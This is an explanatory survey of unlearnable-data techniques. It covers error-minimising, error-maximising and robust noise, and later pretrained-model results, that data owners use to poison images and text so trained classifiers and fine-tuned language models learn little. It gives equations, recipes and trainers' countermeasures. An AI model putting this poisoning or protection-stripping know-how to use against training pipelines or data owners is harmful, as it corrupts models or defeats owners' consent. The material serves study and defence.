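# Unlearnable Data: Noise, Shortcuts and Poisoning, and Their Limits on Text

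## Training, data owners and the meaning of "unlearnable"

Unlearnable data is data that its owner has altered before publication so that people can still use it, but training a model on it barely improves, or worsens, the model's performance on clean test data. The alteration can be faint noise in a photograph, a few out-of-place words in a film review, or a rewording of an exam question. Huang, Ma and colleagues gave the idea its present name in *Unlearnable Examples* (2021) and tested it on images. Other papers use the terms availability attacks, availability poisoning or delusive attacks for much the same thing. Work on text began around 2023, according to *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), and images still dominate the field.

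Developers scrape pictures and text from the open web to train models, often without consent, and people who post a photograph or an essay have few ways to refuse. Altering the data appeals to them because it doesn't require anyone else's cooperation. Whether it works depends on how training uses an example.

### How a model learns from examples

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. A small image classifier has millions of them, and a typical language model has billions. To train a classifier, a developer collects examples, each an input with its correct label, such as a photograph and the word "cat". For each input, the model computes a probability for every possible label. The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the model's answer is. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct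 label. For the cat photograph, the loss is 0.01 if the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.99, 0.69 if it gives 0.5, and 4.6 if it gives 0.01.

Training lowers the average loss in small steps. The gradient lists, for every parameter, how steeply the loss would rise if that parameter went up a little, and one update step moves all the parameters slightly the other way:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \, \nabla_\theta L(\theta_t)$$

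Here $\theta$ is the parameters, $L$ is the average loss over a batch of examples, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Training repeats this step many thousands of times.

How much a training example changes a model's parameters depends on how wrong the model still is about it. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient on the model's raw score for the correct label has size $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that label. This falls from 0.5 at $p = 0.5$ to 0.01 at $p = 0.99$, so an example the model already gets right with near certainty barely changes the parameters. Error-minimising noise uses this effect by changing an input slightly to lower its training loss, so that the model learns little from it.

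Developers want a model that works on new data, and low loss on the training set does not guarantee that. A model can reach nearly 100% accuracy on its training examples by relying on some quirk of them and then fail on new examples. Developers therefore hold back a test set that plays no part in training and report accuracy on that. "Clean" test data is data that nobody has altered, like the data the finished model will be used on.

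### Tokens, pretraining and fine-tuning

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token has an embedding, a vector of numbers that represents it, and all the later arithmetic runs on those vectors. The text supplies its own labels, since at every position the correct answer is simply the token that comes next. The loss for a passage of $T$ tokens is the average of the cross-entropy at each position:

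$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Language models are usually trained in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in vast amounts of text. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, treat this as the stage where the model picks up its knowledge of language and of the world. Fine-tuning then trains the model further for a particular purpose on a much smaller dataset, such as medical questions with their answers. Many trainers save money on fine-tuning by adjusting only a small set of parameters added to the model.

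The model can therefore already do a lot before fine-tuning. Its zero-shot score is its score on a task before any training on the data in question. *TextCloak* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical case. Qwen3-8B, an open model with about eight billion parameters, was tested on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. It answered 78.7% correctly without fine-tuning and 91.9% after fine-tuning on the clean training questions. The training questions added 13.2 points, and a protection can take away at most that gain from a trainer who still has the original model.

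### The owner moves first

Two parties face each other. The data owner publishes the data and wants to stop models learning from it. The trainer collects the data and trains a model on it without the owner's consent. (Readers who go to the papers should watch the vocabulary: most call the trainer the attacker, but some of the work on facial recognition gives that name to the owner.)

Most later work follows the terms set by Huang and colleagues. The owner may alter their own portion of the data before release, but cannot see the rest of the training set, interfere with training, or revise the data afterwards. The owner also does not know which model the trainer will use, so they usually design the alteration on a surrogate model that they can run themselves. In Zhao and colleagues' set-up, for instance, the owner has open language models as surrogates and a small clean validation set on which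 to simulate the fine-tuning.

The data owner may even have to guess what task the trainer has in mind. *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* (2025) points out that protections that make images nearly useless for classification do not reliably carry over to tasks such as object detection or marking out the regions of a picture.

The trainer acts after the data owner and has both the data and full control of the training. An adaptive trainer suspects that the data is protected and tries to counter the protection. For text, Zhao and colleagues consider three such responses: transforming the text before training, adversarial training (which feeds the model deliberately disturbed inputs so that small disturbances stop affecting it), and diluting the protected text with clean text from other sources.

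How much is the second move worth? Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, argue that it settles the matter. They examined Fawkes and LowKey, two tools that alter a person's photographs so that a facial recognition system trained on them fails to recognise that person later. Their reasoning runs like this:

- Once a trainer has scraped an altered photograph, nobody can change the alteration, so it has to defeat every later model as well as today's.
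- The trainer can store the photographs and wait. When a training method appears that resists the old alterations, the trainer applies it to the old photographs.
- If newer photographs carry a newer protection, the trainer ignores them until a method for those turns up too. The old ones are enough to recognise the person.

On this view there is no arms race, because once a trainer has stored a photograph, the owner cannot replace that copy with a better-protected one when a new method appears. Trainers did not have to wait long for models that defeated the existing tools. Fawkes came out in July 2020 and failed against MagFace, a face recognition model of March 2021. LowKey failed against a fine-tuned version of OpenAI's CLIP, a general image model that appeared in the same month as LowKey. Because both tools were public, a trainer who did not want to wait could also run either one on other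 people's photographs, then train a model to treat each original and its altered copy alike.

The argument is good, but it depends on faces changing slowly, so that a ten-year-old photograph still identifies its subject. Some text, such as a textbook or a novel, keeps its value in the same way, but other text becomes outdated. An owner whose material is useless to a trainer after a year needs protection for only that year.

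Protection also depends on how many trainers would try to remove it. In *ExpShield*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2024) distinguish a conservative trainer who obeys crawling rules, a moderate one who ignores them but does not look for protections, and an aggressive one who finds and removes protections. They design for the moderate trainer because, they argue, removing protections takes effort, gains little and adds legal risk. That seems reasonable for bulk collection, where any single page hardly matters, but much less convincing for a trainer who wants one particular dataset. A trainer who simply waits for better models may also overcome a protection without knowing it exists, so owners whose data stays useful for a long time can't rely much on trainers' low motivation.

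### What counts as unlearnable

In *Towards Operationalizing Right to Data Protection*, Java, Shahid and Agarwal (2024) give a definition of "unlearnable" that suits text. A dataset is unlearnable if a model fine-tuned on it fits the training data well but fails on clean test data, and if the altered text keeps the meaning of the original.

The condition on meaning prevents an owner from simply publishing gibberish. The condition on training accuracy excludes data that no model can fit, which anyone training a model would notice within the first hour. In Java and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the training loss on protected text fell smoothly, with no sign of a problem. The test data has to be clean because altered test data would contain the same planted patterns as the training data, so the model would appear to perform well.

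Protecting images can sharply reduce the accuracy of a model trained on them. Huang and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Its test accuracy was 94.77% after training on clean images and 19.93% after training on protected copies, where guessing would give 10%. The protection changed no pixel value by more than 8 on a scale of 255, which most people cannot see. Text has no equally simple bound. Zhao and colleagues penalise a rewrite when its similarity to the original, as measured by another language model, drops below 0.9, and they also ask human raters.

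A more formal version comes from Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*. Let $M$ be the trained model's score on clean test data. The owner wants

$$\Pr[M \le \tau] \ge 1 - \alpha$$

with the ceiling $\tau$ and the failure probability $\alpha$ both as small as possible, for every training method a trainer might choose. Nobody can test every training method. An experiment covers a finite list of models and recipes, and "unlearnable" in the title of a paper means unlearnable by that list. The same team found, in experiments on both images and text, that the effect can be shallow: a small change to the trained model's parameters may recover ability that the low test score had suggested was never there.

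Papers also disagree about how low test accuracy should go. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, divide earlier work into papers that aim for the accuracy of random guessing and papers that aim for the lowest possible accuracy. They prefer random guessing, with good reason. A model that calls every cat a dog and every dog a cat has zero accuracy, but it has learned to tell them apart perfectly, and a trainer who notices can simply swap the names.

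By their standard, a model trained on a set that is 30% clean and 70% protected should do as well as one trained on the clean 30% alone, because the protected part should contribute nothing. Existing methods do not always meet this standard. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports that training on the clean half of CIFAR-10 alone gave 91.16% test accuracy, and that adding the protected half raised this to 92.51%.

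Accuracy may not apply to models that generate content rather than classify it. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026), a survey of protections for images, instead counts poor output quality, failed imitation of a particular person or style, and misdirected fine-tuning as signs that a protection works.

Several related techniques share this motive but work differently. With crawler exclusion, the data owner asks crawlers to stay away, for example through a robots.txt file, but cannot stop those that ignore the request. Watermarking hides a signal in the data so that the owner can later test whether a model trained on it, but does not prevent the model from learning from the data. Machine unlearning removes the influence of chosen data from a trained model, which, as *CounterPersona* (2026) notes, requires control over the model that an outside data owner lacks. Agnew, Jiang and colleagues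 (2024), in *Data Defenses Against Large Language Models*, insert short strings into a text to disrupt a trained model when it reads the page, which is separate from what a model would learn by training on it.

### Three goals, and how much of the gain survives

Papers on protected text report success against three different goals, and it is easy to mistake one for another.

In its weakest sense, "unlearnable" means that training on the protected data gives lower accuracy than training on the clean data. Zhao and colleagues mainly measure this drop, subtracting the accuracy after protected training from the accuracy after clean training. A positive difference means that the protection had some effect, but the model may still have learned something useful from the data.

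A stricter goal is for the trained model to score no better than it did zero-shot. Most owners presumably want this, because the trainer then gains nothing from taking the data. Java and colleagues report their results as points above or below the zero-shot score.

The remaining goal is to keep the model from memorising passages, so that it neither recites the owner's text nor reveals that the text was in its training data. This has little to do with accuracy. In *ExpShield*, Liu and colleagues state that their data owner does not want to make the model better or worse. A model could meet this goal completely and still have learned everything useful in the text.

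Retained gain connects the two goals that concern accuracy. It is the improvement over zero-shot after training on protected data, divided by the improvement after training on clean data:

$$\text{retained gain} = \frac{S_{\text{protected}} - S_{\text{zero-shot}}}{S_{\text{clean}} - S_{\text{zero-shot}}}$$

Suppose a model scores 60 zero-shot, 80 after training on clean data and 75 after training on protected data. The trainer still gains 15 of the 20 points that clean data would have given, so 75% of the gain is retained, even though a paper could truthfully report that the protection lowers accuracy by 5 points. A value of 100% means that the protection did not reduce the gain, 0% that the data was useless to the trainer, and a negative value that training on it made the model worse.

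Published results span this whole range, sometimes within one paper. The retained gains below follow from the scores that the two papers report.

| Source | Task and model | Zero-shot | Clean | Protected | Drop from clean | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java and colleagues | Polarity, Phi-3-medium | 30.2 | 65.6 | 56.9 | 8.7 | 76% |
| Zhao and colleagues | MATH, Qwen3-8B | 20.7 | 38.5 | 34.5 | 4.0 | 78% |
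| Zhao and colleagues | RACE, Qwen3-8B | 76.6 | 89.3 | 83.8 | 5.5 | 57% |
| Zhao and colleagues | ARC-Challenge, Qwen3-8B | 78.7 | 91.9 | 37.7 | 54.2 | −311% |

(Polarity is a set of tasks on judging whether a text is positive or negative, MATH is a set of mathematics problems, and RACE tests reading comprehension.) Averages can hide this spread. Qwen3-8B averaged 51.7 across all six datasets after Zhao and colleagues' protected training, well below its zero-shot average of 58.3, but it finished above its zero-shot score on three of them.

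The retained-gain ratio becomes unstable when clean training helps only a little, so the raw scores need to be reported with it. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, clean training added just 3.7 points, so one point of ordinary variation between runs would shift the retained gain by 27 percentage points. A very negative ratio is also less of a success than it looks, because a trainer with a handful of clean test questions will see the damage, discard the fine-tuned model and go back to the original. That brings the retained gain back to zero, and the trainer will also know that something is wrong with the data.

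A classifier trained from scratch has no meaningful zero-shot score, but chance accuracy can serve as the baseline instead. ResNet-18 retained about 12% of its possible gain over chance in Huang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Priors Backfire*, applied the same kind of noise but started with a ResNet-18 pretrained on other images. It reached 61.82% accuracy, against 84.10% with clean data, and so retained about 70% of the gain. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different training recipes, but the gap is large. That gap is directly relevant to text, where trainers nearly always start with a pretrained model.

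## Adversarial noise that lowers or raises the training loss

Training computes how the loss changes with each model parameter. The same calculation gives the change with each pixel of the input, so anyone with a model can work out which faint changes to a photograph would raise or lower the model's loss on it. Researchers call this noise adversarial because they first used it to attack trained classifiers, adding it to photographs so that the classifiers would mislabel them. A data owner instead adds the noise to photographs before anyone trains on them.

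Some tools for data owners add noise that lowers the training loss, and others add noise that raises it. Oddly, both kinds of noise can ruin a model's accuracy on clean images.

### Error-minimising noise

For each image $x_i$ with label $y_i$, Huang and colleagues look for noise $\delta_i$ that brings the loss of a surrogate model $f_\theta$ close to zero:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x_i + \delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

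The condition under the second "min" means that no pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$. The surrogate's parameters and the noise both change so as to lower the same loss, hence the name min-min objective. For sample-wise noise on CIFAR-10, the procedure alternates between the two:

1. Train the surrogate for ten batches on the images with their current noise.
2. Hold the surrogate fixed and adjust the noise on every image in 20 small steps.
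3. Return to the surrogate, and stop once it misclassifies fewer than 1% of the noisy images.

Each small step on the noise follows a standard recipe, projected gradient descent:

$$x'_{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\big(x'_t - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x'_t), y))\big)$$

The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient component, so every pixel value moves by the same small amount $\alpha$ in the direction that lowers the loss. The projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ then clips any value more than $\epsilon$ from the original photograph back to that limit. Huang and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 8 on the 255-point scale for CIFAR-10 and 16 for the larger photographs of ImageNet, a big collection of labelled web images. They set $\alpha$ to a tenth of $\epsilon$.

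The noise works well only if the surrogate's training turns are short. This is probably because a fully trained surrogate would already classify the photographs by their content with a low loss, leaving little loss for the noise to reduce.

The noise can differ from image to image (sample-wise) or be identical for all images of a class (class-wise), so that every cat photograph carries one pattern and every dog photograph another. Huang and colleagues needed about 10% of the time of an ordinary training run to compute class-wise noise for CIFAR-10, and about 60% for sample-wise noise. Class-wise noise also reduced accuracy more. It lowered ResNet-18's accuracy to 16.42% on CIFAR-10, against 19.93% for sample-wise noise, and to 2.70% on a hundred ImageNet classes, against 12.20%. But class-wise noise is easier to find, as the team concedes. Averaging a few thousand cat photographs blurs away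 the cats and leaves the pattern.

For class-wise noise, careful optimisation perhaps matters less than one would think. Huang and colleagues also tried plain random patterns, one per class, and these too stopped the model from learning anything useful in the middle and later stages of training. However, the model still learned real content during roughly the first 15 passes through the data, so a trainer who stopped there kept a usable model. Error-minimising noise worked from start to finish. Optimisation matters more for sample-wise noise, because a different random pattern on each image did almost nothing.

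The owner does not need to guess the trainer's model exactly. Huang and colleagues computed sample-wise noise on ResNet-18, and it held three other image classifiers to between 19% and 29% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They also computed class-wise noise on ImageNet, matched its classes to those in CIFAR-10 (such as "Siamese cat" to "cat"), and applied the noise to CIFAR-10, where accuracy ended near 10%.

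### How a low loss stalls training

A classifier with only two labels is enough to show the mechanism. It gives each image a score $s = w \cdot x$, the sum of the pixel values times their weights, and turns the score into a probability for the true label, $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. The loss is $-\ln p$, and one training step changes the weights by

$$\Delta w = \eta\,(1 - p)\,x$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Suppose the model gives a cat photograph a probability of 0.60 for "cat". The loss is 0.51 and the factor $1-p$ is 0.40. The owner now adds noise that lifts the probability to 0.99. The loss drops to 0.01 and the factor to 0.01, so the photograph moves the weights only one-fortieth as far as before. Forty passes over the protected photograph do roughly the work of one pass over the original.

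Invisible noise can shift a probability that much because small changes add up over many pixels. Raising the probability from 0.60 to 0.99 takes a rise of about 4.2 in the score. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32 by 32 pixels in three colours). If each value moves by 8/255 in the direction that raises the score, the total rise is about 96 times the average size of a weight, so an average size of 0.044 is enough.

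This example describes the surrogate, but the trainer's model starts from random parameters and at first doesn't give any label a 99% probability, with or without noise. So it does learn at first, and the link between the noise and the label is the easiest thing to learn. Once it has learned that link, $p$ is high, the factor $1-p$ is tiny, and training stalls before the model has learned what a cat looks like. Huang and colleagues describe the noise as leaving "nothing" to learn, which is a bit imprecise, since the model does learn the noise.

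They thought this applied only to class-wise noise, because sample-wise noise has no explicit connection with the label. Later researchers found that even sample-wise noise contains simple patterns that a linear classifier can sort by label.

Li and colleagues found direct evidence of the stalling in *When Priors Backfire*. They measured how far a ResNet-18's parameters moved during training on CIFAR-10. With random initialisation, the parameters moved much less on images with error-minimising noise than on clean ones.

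### Protecting part of the data

A data owner rarely controls a whole training set. Huang and colleagues therefore protected between 20% and 80% of CIFAR-10 with sample-wise noise, trained ResNet-18 on the mixture, and compared it with a model trained on the clean part alone. The last column of the table, calculated from their scores, gives the improvement from adding the protected images as a share of the improvement from adding the same images clean.

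| Share protected | Clean part alone | Clean and protected parts | Improvement | Share of the clean improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 93.75 | 94.38 | 0.63 | 53% |
| 40% | 92.56 | 93.10 | 0.54 | 23% |
| 60% | 89.77 | 91.90 | 2.13 | 41% |
| 80% | 84.30 | 86.85 | 2.55 | 24% |

With 80% of the images protected, the model still reaches about 87%, because 10,000 clean photographs are enough for a decent classifier. Owners who hope to damage the trainer's model will be disappointed. Owners who only want their own pictures to contribute nothing come closer, though the pictures still contributed between a quarter and a half of their normal value. (Some of that may come from the larger dataset simply allowing more training steps, and the differences at 20% and 40% are small enough for chance to matter.)

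Noise protects data much better when the owner controls a complete class. When Huang and colleagues added class-wise noise to only the bird photographs, the trained model misclassified nearly every clean bird photograph but classified the other nine classes normally.

The face recognition study applies this to people, treating each person as a class. The team protected every photograph of 50 of the 10,575 people in the WebFace dataset. They computed the noise on a separate set of photographs of 100 celebrities, as a member of the public might have to. A network trained on the protected and unprotected photographs together recognised clean photographs of the 50 people 16% of the time, compared with 86% for everyone else. This result assumes that the trainer has no unprotected photographs of the 50 people.

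Face verification was much harder to stop. A verification system computes a vector of features for each of two photographs and compares the vectors, so it can match people who were never in its training data. The 50 protected people remained easy to verify because the network had learned from the other 10,525 people what distinguishes faces in general. Verification collapsed only when Huang and colleagues protected every photograph in WebFace. The chance that the system rated a random matching pair as more alike than a random non-matching pair then fell from 0.9975 to 0.5321, where 0.5 is guessing. One person can't protect a whole training set, and a company that identifies strangers from their photographs would have good reason to use this kind of system.

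### Error-maximising noise

The opposite approach came out a few months later. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, train a surrogate on clean data, freeze its parameters $\theta^*$, and look for noise that makes it as wrong as possible:

$$\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f_{\theta^*}(x_i + \delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

To make noise that raises the loss, the owner runs the standard adversarial attack on an already trained classifier, the surrogate, using 250 steps of projected gradient descent to increase the loss instead of decreasing it. The owner then publishes the altered photographs with their true labels. Because the surrogate stays fixed, the owner can process photographs as they arrive, whereas the alternating method needs the whole collection at once.

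In a second version, which the team calls class-targeted, the owner picks one wrong class for each true class and pushes every image of the true class towards it. For CIFAR-10, the team picked the class three places down the list, so all cats were pushed towards "frog" and all frogs towards "truck".

With the pixel limit at 8, error-maximising noise cut ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.56% to 6.25%, below the 10% expected from random guessing. In the same test, accuracy was 19.85% with error-minimising noise and 90.52% with random noise. The 6.25% figure somewhat overstates the effect, because the plain version's results vary between runs and the paper reports one of the better ones. The class-targeted version gives steadier results and reduced accuracy to 7.25%.

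The choice between plain and class-targeted noise mattered far more on the full ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. Plain noise reduced accuracy from 66.56% to 36.63%, and class-targeted noise reduced it to 1.45%. Fowl and colleagues suspect that plain attacks push most images towards a handful of classes, so the added features are poor predictors of the label and the model does not use them. In the WebFace test, class-targeted noise cut recognition of the protected people to 8%, half the rate with error-minimising noise.

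These results contradict Huang and colleagues, who found that models still learned well from data with sample-wise error-maximising noise. The strength of the attack probably explains most of the disagreement. Huang and colleagues used 20 steps. In Fowl and colleagues' tests on ResNet-18, accuracy was 76.35% with a one-step attack, 16.53% with 50 steps, 9.87% with 100 and 6.25% with 250. The methods also differ in other ways, so the comparison isn't clean.

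Mixing in clean data helps the trainer here as well. With a tenth of CIFAR-10 left clean, training on the clean part alone gave 82.30% accuracy, and adding the protected nine-tenths raised this to 85.34%. That three-point gain is a quarter of what the same images would have added without the noise, and Huang and colleagues found about the same fraction with 80% of the data protected. Fowl and colleagues, though, treat the gain as insignificant and contrast it with the slight benefit from error-minimising noise. Once half of the data was clean, the protected half added nothing.

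A model trained on these photographs fits them almost perfectly, with 99.99% training accuracy, but it classifies only 6.16% of the original versions correctly. It also makes the mistakes the owner planned. If the noise pushed cats towards "frog", the model labels clean frogs as cats. Apparently the noise put frog features into the cat photographs, and the model learned to associate those features with the label "cat".

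Fowl and colleagues checked this by relabelling each altered photograph with the class that the surrogate assigned to it, so a cat altered towards "frog" was labelled "frog". When they trained again, accuracy on clean test images rose from 6.25% to between 76% and 79%, depending on how they encoded the labels. In a variation, they removed every photograph of a cat from the relabelled set. The trained model could still recognise clean images of cats, although the only training images labelled "cat" were photographs of other things altered towards "cat".

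### Non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, had already proposed an explanation for why faint noise can carry this much information. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to average zero. With two classes labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

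$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0$$

It is robustly useful if it still agrees after an opponent has changed the image as harmfully as the pixel limit allows:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta} \; y \cdot f(x + \delta)\Big] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0$$

A useful feature that fails the second condition is non-robust. The shape of an ear is presumably robust, since changing each pixel by 3% won't turn it into another shape. A faint regularity in texture may predict the label very well but reverse under the same change. Standard training lowers the loss using any feature that predicts the label, whether or not the feature is robust.

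To show that such features exist in ordinary photographs, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled to a person. For each CIFAR-10 image, they chose a target class at random, added small noise until a normally trained classifier predicted that class, and then changed the label to match. A photograph that still looks like a dog might now be labelled "ship". A new model trained on this set scored 63.3% on the normal test set.

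A harder variant gave all the images in each class the same wrong label, so a model that learned to recognize dogs by their visible features would consistently mislabel them. The model still scored 43.7%, compared with 10% for guessing. Nothing a person can see in those images would teach the correct labels, so the model must have learned them from the noise.

Fowl and colleagues' method is close to the same experiment, but it leaves the labels unchanged. Ilyas and colleagues add the features of a ship to an image and label it "ship", which teaches the model a correct association, whereas the data owner adds those features to an image of a dog and keeps the label "dog", which teaches it a false one. When Fowl and colleagues computed their noise on an adversarially trained surrogate, which relied mainly on robust features, ResNet-18 still reached 81.79% accuracy on clean images. This fits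 the account well, because the owner can't use a surrogate that ignores non-robust features to find them.

The theory also explains why noise computed on one model works on another. Two models trained on similar photographs tend to pick up similar non-robust features, so an owner who manipulates those features for the surrogate also manipulates them for the trainer's model. Ilyas and colleagues tested this on five architectures and found that those that learned most from the mislabelled-looking images were also the most easily fooled by noise from the original model.

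Not all adversarial noise works like this, as Ilyas and colleagues say. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes what it calls adversarial bugs, inputs that exploit a blind spot in one particular set of trained weights without adding or removing any real feature. Such noise would protect data poorly, because the trainer's model will have different blind spots.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) raises a different objection, which is that if non-robust features were as useful as natural ones, a model should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. This objection matters for people who train models on unlabeled images. It barely weakens the explanation of Fowl and colleagues' results, because that explanation only requires the features to help a classifier trained on labels.

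### Why opposite objectives both lower test accuracy

"Minimising" and "maximising" refer to the loss of different models. Error-maximising noise raises the loss of a surrogate that has already learned from clean photographs. It doesn't keep the trainer's loss high, as the 99.99% training accuracy shows. By the end of training the trainer sees a low loss with either kind of noise, and either way the model has come to rely on the noise to get there. (Class-targeted noise is itself the result of a minimisation, only with the wrong label in the formula.)

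The two kinds of noise lead to different results on clean test images. A model trained with error-minimising noise relies on patterns that these images lack, so it does only somewhat better than guessing. Error-maximising noise adds features that also occur in clean photographs of another class. The model gives those photographs the label it learned for the features, which is wrong, so it scores below chance.

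A trainer might try to repair such a model by swapping the class names back. Fowl and colleagues argue that the trainer can't correct the labels, because the corrected labels come from the surrogate, which has to be trained on the clean data. That seems right for the plain version, where different cats move towards different classes. With class-targeted noise, however, the trainer only has to work out which name replaced which. A few dozen clean photographs with known labels would probably show that the model classifies frogs as "cat" and trucks as "frog", and renaming the outputs should then recover a good part of the accuracy.

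### Robust error-minimising noise

Adversarial training defeats both error-minimising and error-maximising noise. At every step, the trainer computes new error-maximising noise against the current model and adds it to the training data. According to *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2022), error-minimising noise fails because the trainer's noise raises the loss that the data owner's noise had lowered, which restores the gradient.

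Their answer is to look for noise that keeps the loss low even after the trainer has done their worst:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \min_{\|\delta^u_i\| \le \rho_u} \; \max_{\|\delta^a_i\| \le \rho_a} L\big(f_\theta(x_i + \delta^u_i + \delta^a_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $\delta^u_i$ is the owner's noise, with limit $\rho_u$, and $\delta^a_i$ is the noise the owner expects from the trainer, with limit $\rho_a$. The owner's limit has to be larger than the trainer's, because otherwise the trainer's noise can cancel the owner's exactly, and the worst-case loss is at least as high as on the clean image. Fu and colleagues set the owner's limit at 8 to keep the noise invisible, and planned for a trainer's limit of up to 4.

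Noise computed from the formula alone lost its effect under the random cropping and flipping that most trainers apply. Fu and colleagues therefore minimised the average loss over several random crops and flips of each image. Under adversarial training with limit 2, models reached 91.76% accuracy when the noise was computed without this averaging and 30.69% when it was computed with it.

The table gives ResNet-18's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images. The owner's limit is 8 throughout, and the robust noise allows for a trainer's limit of 4.

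| Trainer's limit in adversarial training | Clean data | Error-minimising | Error-maximising (class-targeted) | Robust error-minimising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 94.66 | 13.20 | 22.51 | 27.09 |
| 2 | 92.37 | 71.43 | 90.53 | 30.69 |
| 4 | 89.51 | 88.62 | 88.02 | 48.16 |

(Fu and colleagues made all the noise themselves. Their class-targeted noise was much weaker in ordinary training than in Fowl and colleagues' own experiments, which gives an idea of how far these numbers depend on the training recipe.)

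Robust noise is clearly the best of the three once the trainer uses adversarial training, but at a limit of 4 the trainer still keeps 48% of the possible gain over chance. Against ordinary training, plain noise works better, giving 13% instead of 27%. The protection also depends on the architecture. DenseNet-121, another standard classifier, reached 81.48% on robustly protected images at a limit of 4, close to the 83.27% it reached on clean images.

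The protection is weaker still when it covers only part of the dataset. With 80% of CIFAR-10 protected and adversarial training at limit 4, training on the clean fifth alone gave 79.41% accuracy, and adding the protected images raised this to 88.09%. Clean copies of those images would have raised it to 89.51%, so the protected images provided about 86% of the gain that clean ones would have. At limit 2, they added nothing. Protecting part of a dataset therefore works against mild adversarial training but offers almost no protection against the stronger kind.

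Generating this noise takes considerable computation, because each update to the owner's noise requires several rounds of computing the trainer's noise first. Training the noise generator for CIFAR-10 took Fu and colleagues 22.6 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 0.4 hours for plain error-minimising noise. For a hundred ImageNet classes it took 51.2 hours on four processors, compared with 3.9. Adversarial training at limit 4 also lowers the trainer's accuracy by five points, even on clean data. But the trainer only has to run it once for a whole scraped collection, while every owner has to generate their own noise.

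### Image noise in 2025 and 2026

All three methods date from 2021 and 2022, and their designers tested them mainly on models trained from random parameters. Most people who train an image classifier start from one already trained on a large collection such as ImageNet. By 2026 this practice had become the main problem for image noise.

Making error-minimising noise robust to adversarial training did not help. Li and colleagues' pretrained ResNet-18 reached 74.46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the robust noise and 61.82% with the plain noise, so the robust version protected the owner's data less. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, the model reached 55.53% with plain noise and 55.73% with clean data, so the noise gave almost no protection.

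The stalling also disappears. The pretrained model's parameters moved about as far on the noisy images as on clean ones, and its test accuracy rose with its training accuracy, so it was learning real content. When Li and colleagues replaced its pretrained layers with random ones, a few at a time, the noise gradually regained its effect. As described above, the noise works on a new model because it is quicker to learn than the content. A pretrained model already has features for fur and wings, and connecting them to ten labels takes hardly any time.

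Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, traced the resistance to the early layers. When they froze the first two of a pretrained ResNet-18's four blocks, leaving those parameters unchanged during training, accuracy on CIFAR-10 with error-minimising noise was 64.93%, compared with 18.47% for a model trained from scratch. With robust noise, the figures were 45.76% and 17.25%.

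With one other kind of noise, accuracy rose from 13.91% to 79.27% when the first two blocks were frozen, but was only 12.41% when the last two were frozen instead. Wang and colleagues argue that the early layers of a pretrained model respond to patterns found in natural images, and so filter out most of the noise, which does not resemble those patterns, before the later layers can learn from it.

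One possible remedy is to use a pretrained surrogate. Wang and colleagues found that this works if the owner's surrogate and the trainer's model have the same pretrained parameters, but carries over poorly to other models. Li and colleagues found little benefit even with a shared starting point, as the result for error-minimising noise went from 61.82% to 59.84%.

Both teams then designed new noise for this purpose. Wang and colleagues constrain their noise to resemble natural features in the early layers so that it passes the filter, and they report that it remains effective when those layers are frozen.

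Li and colleagues' method, BAIT, optimises the noise to override the image content. It uses one pattern per class and alternates between two steps. First, the surrogate trains on images with the pattern of their own class and their true label. Then BAIT adds the "frog" pattern to photographs of other things, such as cats, and adjusts the pattern until the surrogate classifies them as frogs. Plain error-minimising noise only has to help the surrogate classify frog photographs as frogs, which their content already supports. Because BAIT's frog pattern is optimised against conflicting content, even a pretrained model relies on the pattern first when it trains on the frog photographs the owner publishes with it.

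BAIT works well in the team's tests. The pretrained ResNet-18 scored only 14.40% on CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, and 20.77% on CIFAR-100. The noise remained effective under JPEG compression until the compression visibly damaged the pictures. Pretrained vision transformers, which are more advanced models, resisted all the noises better, but BAIT was still the most effective against them.

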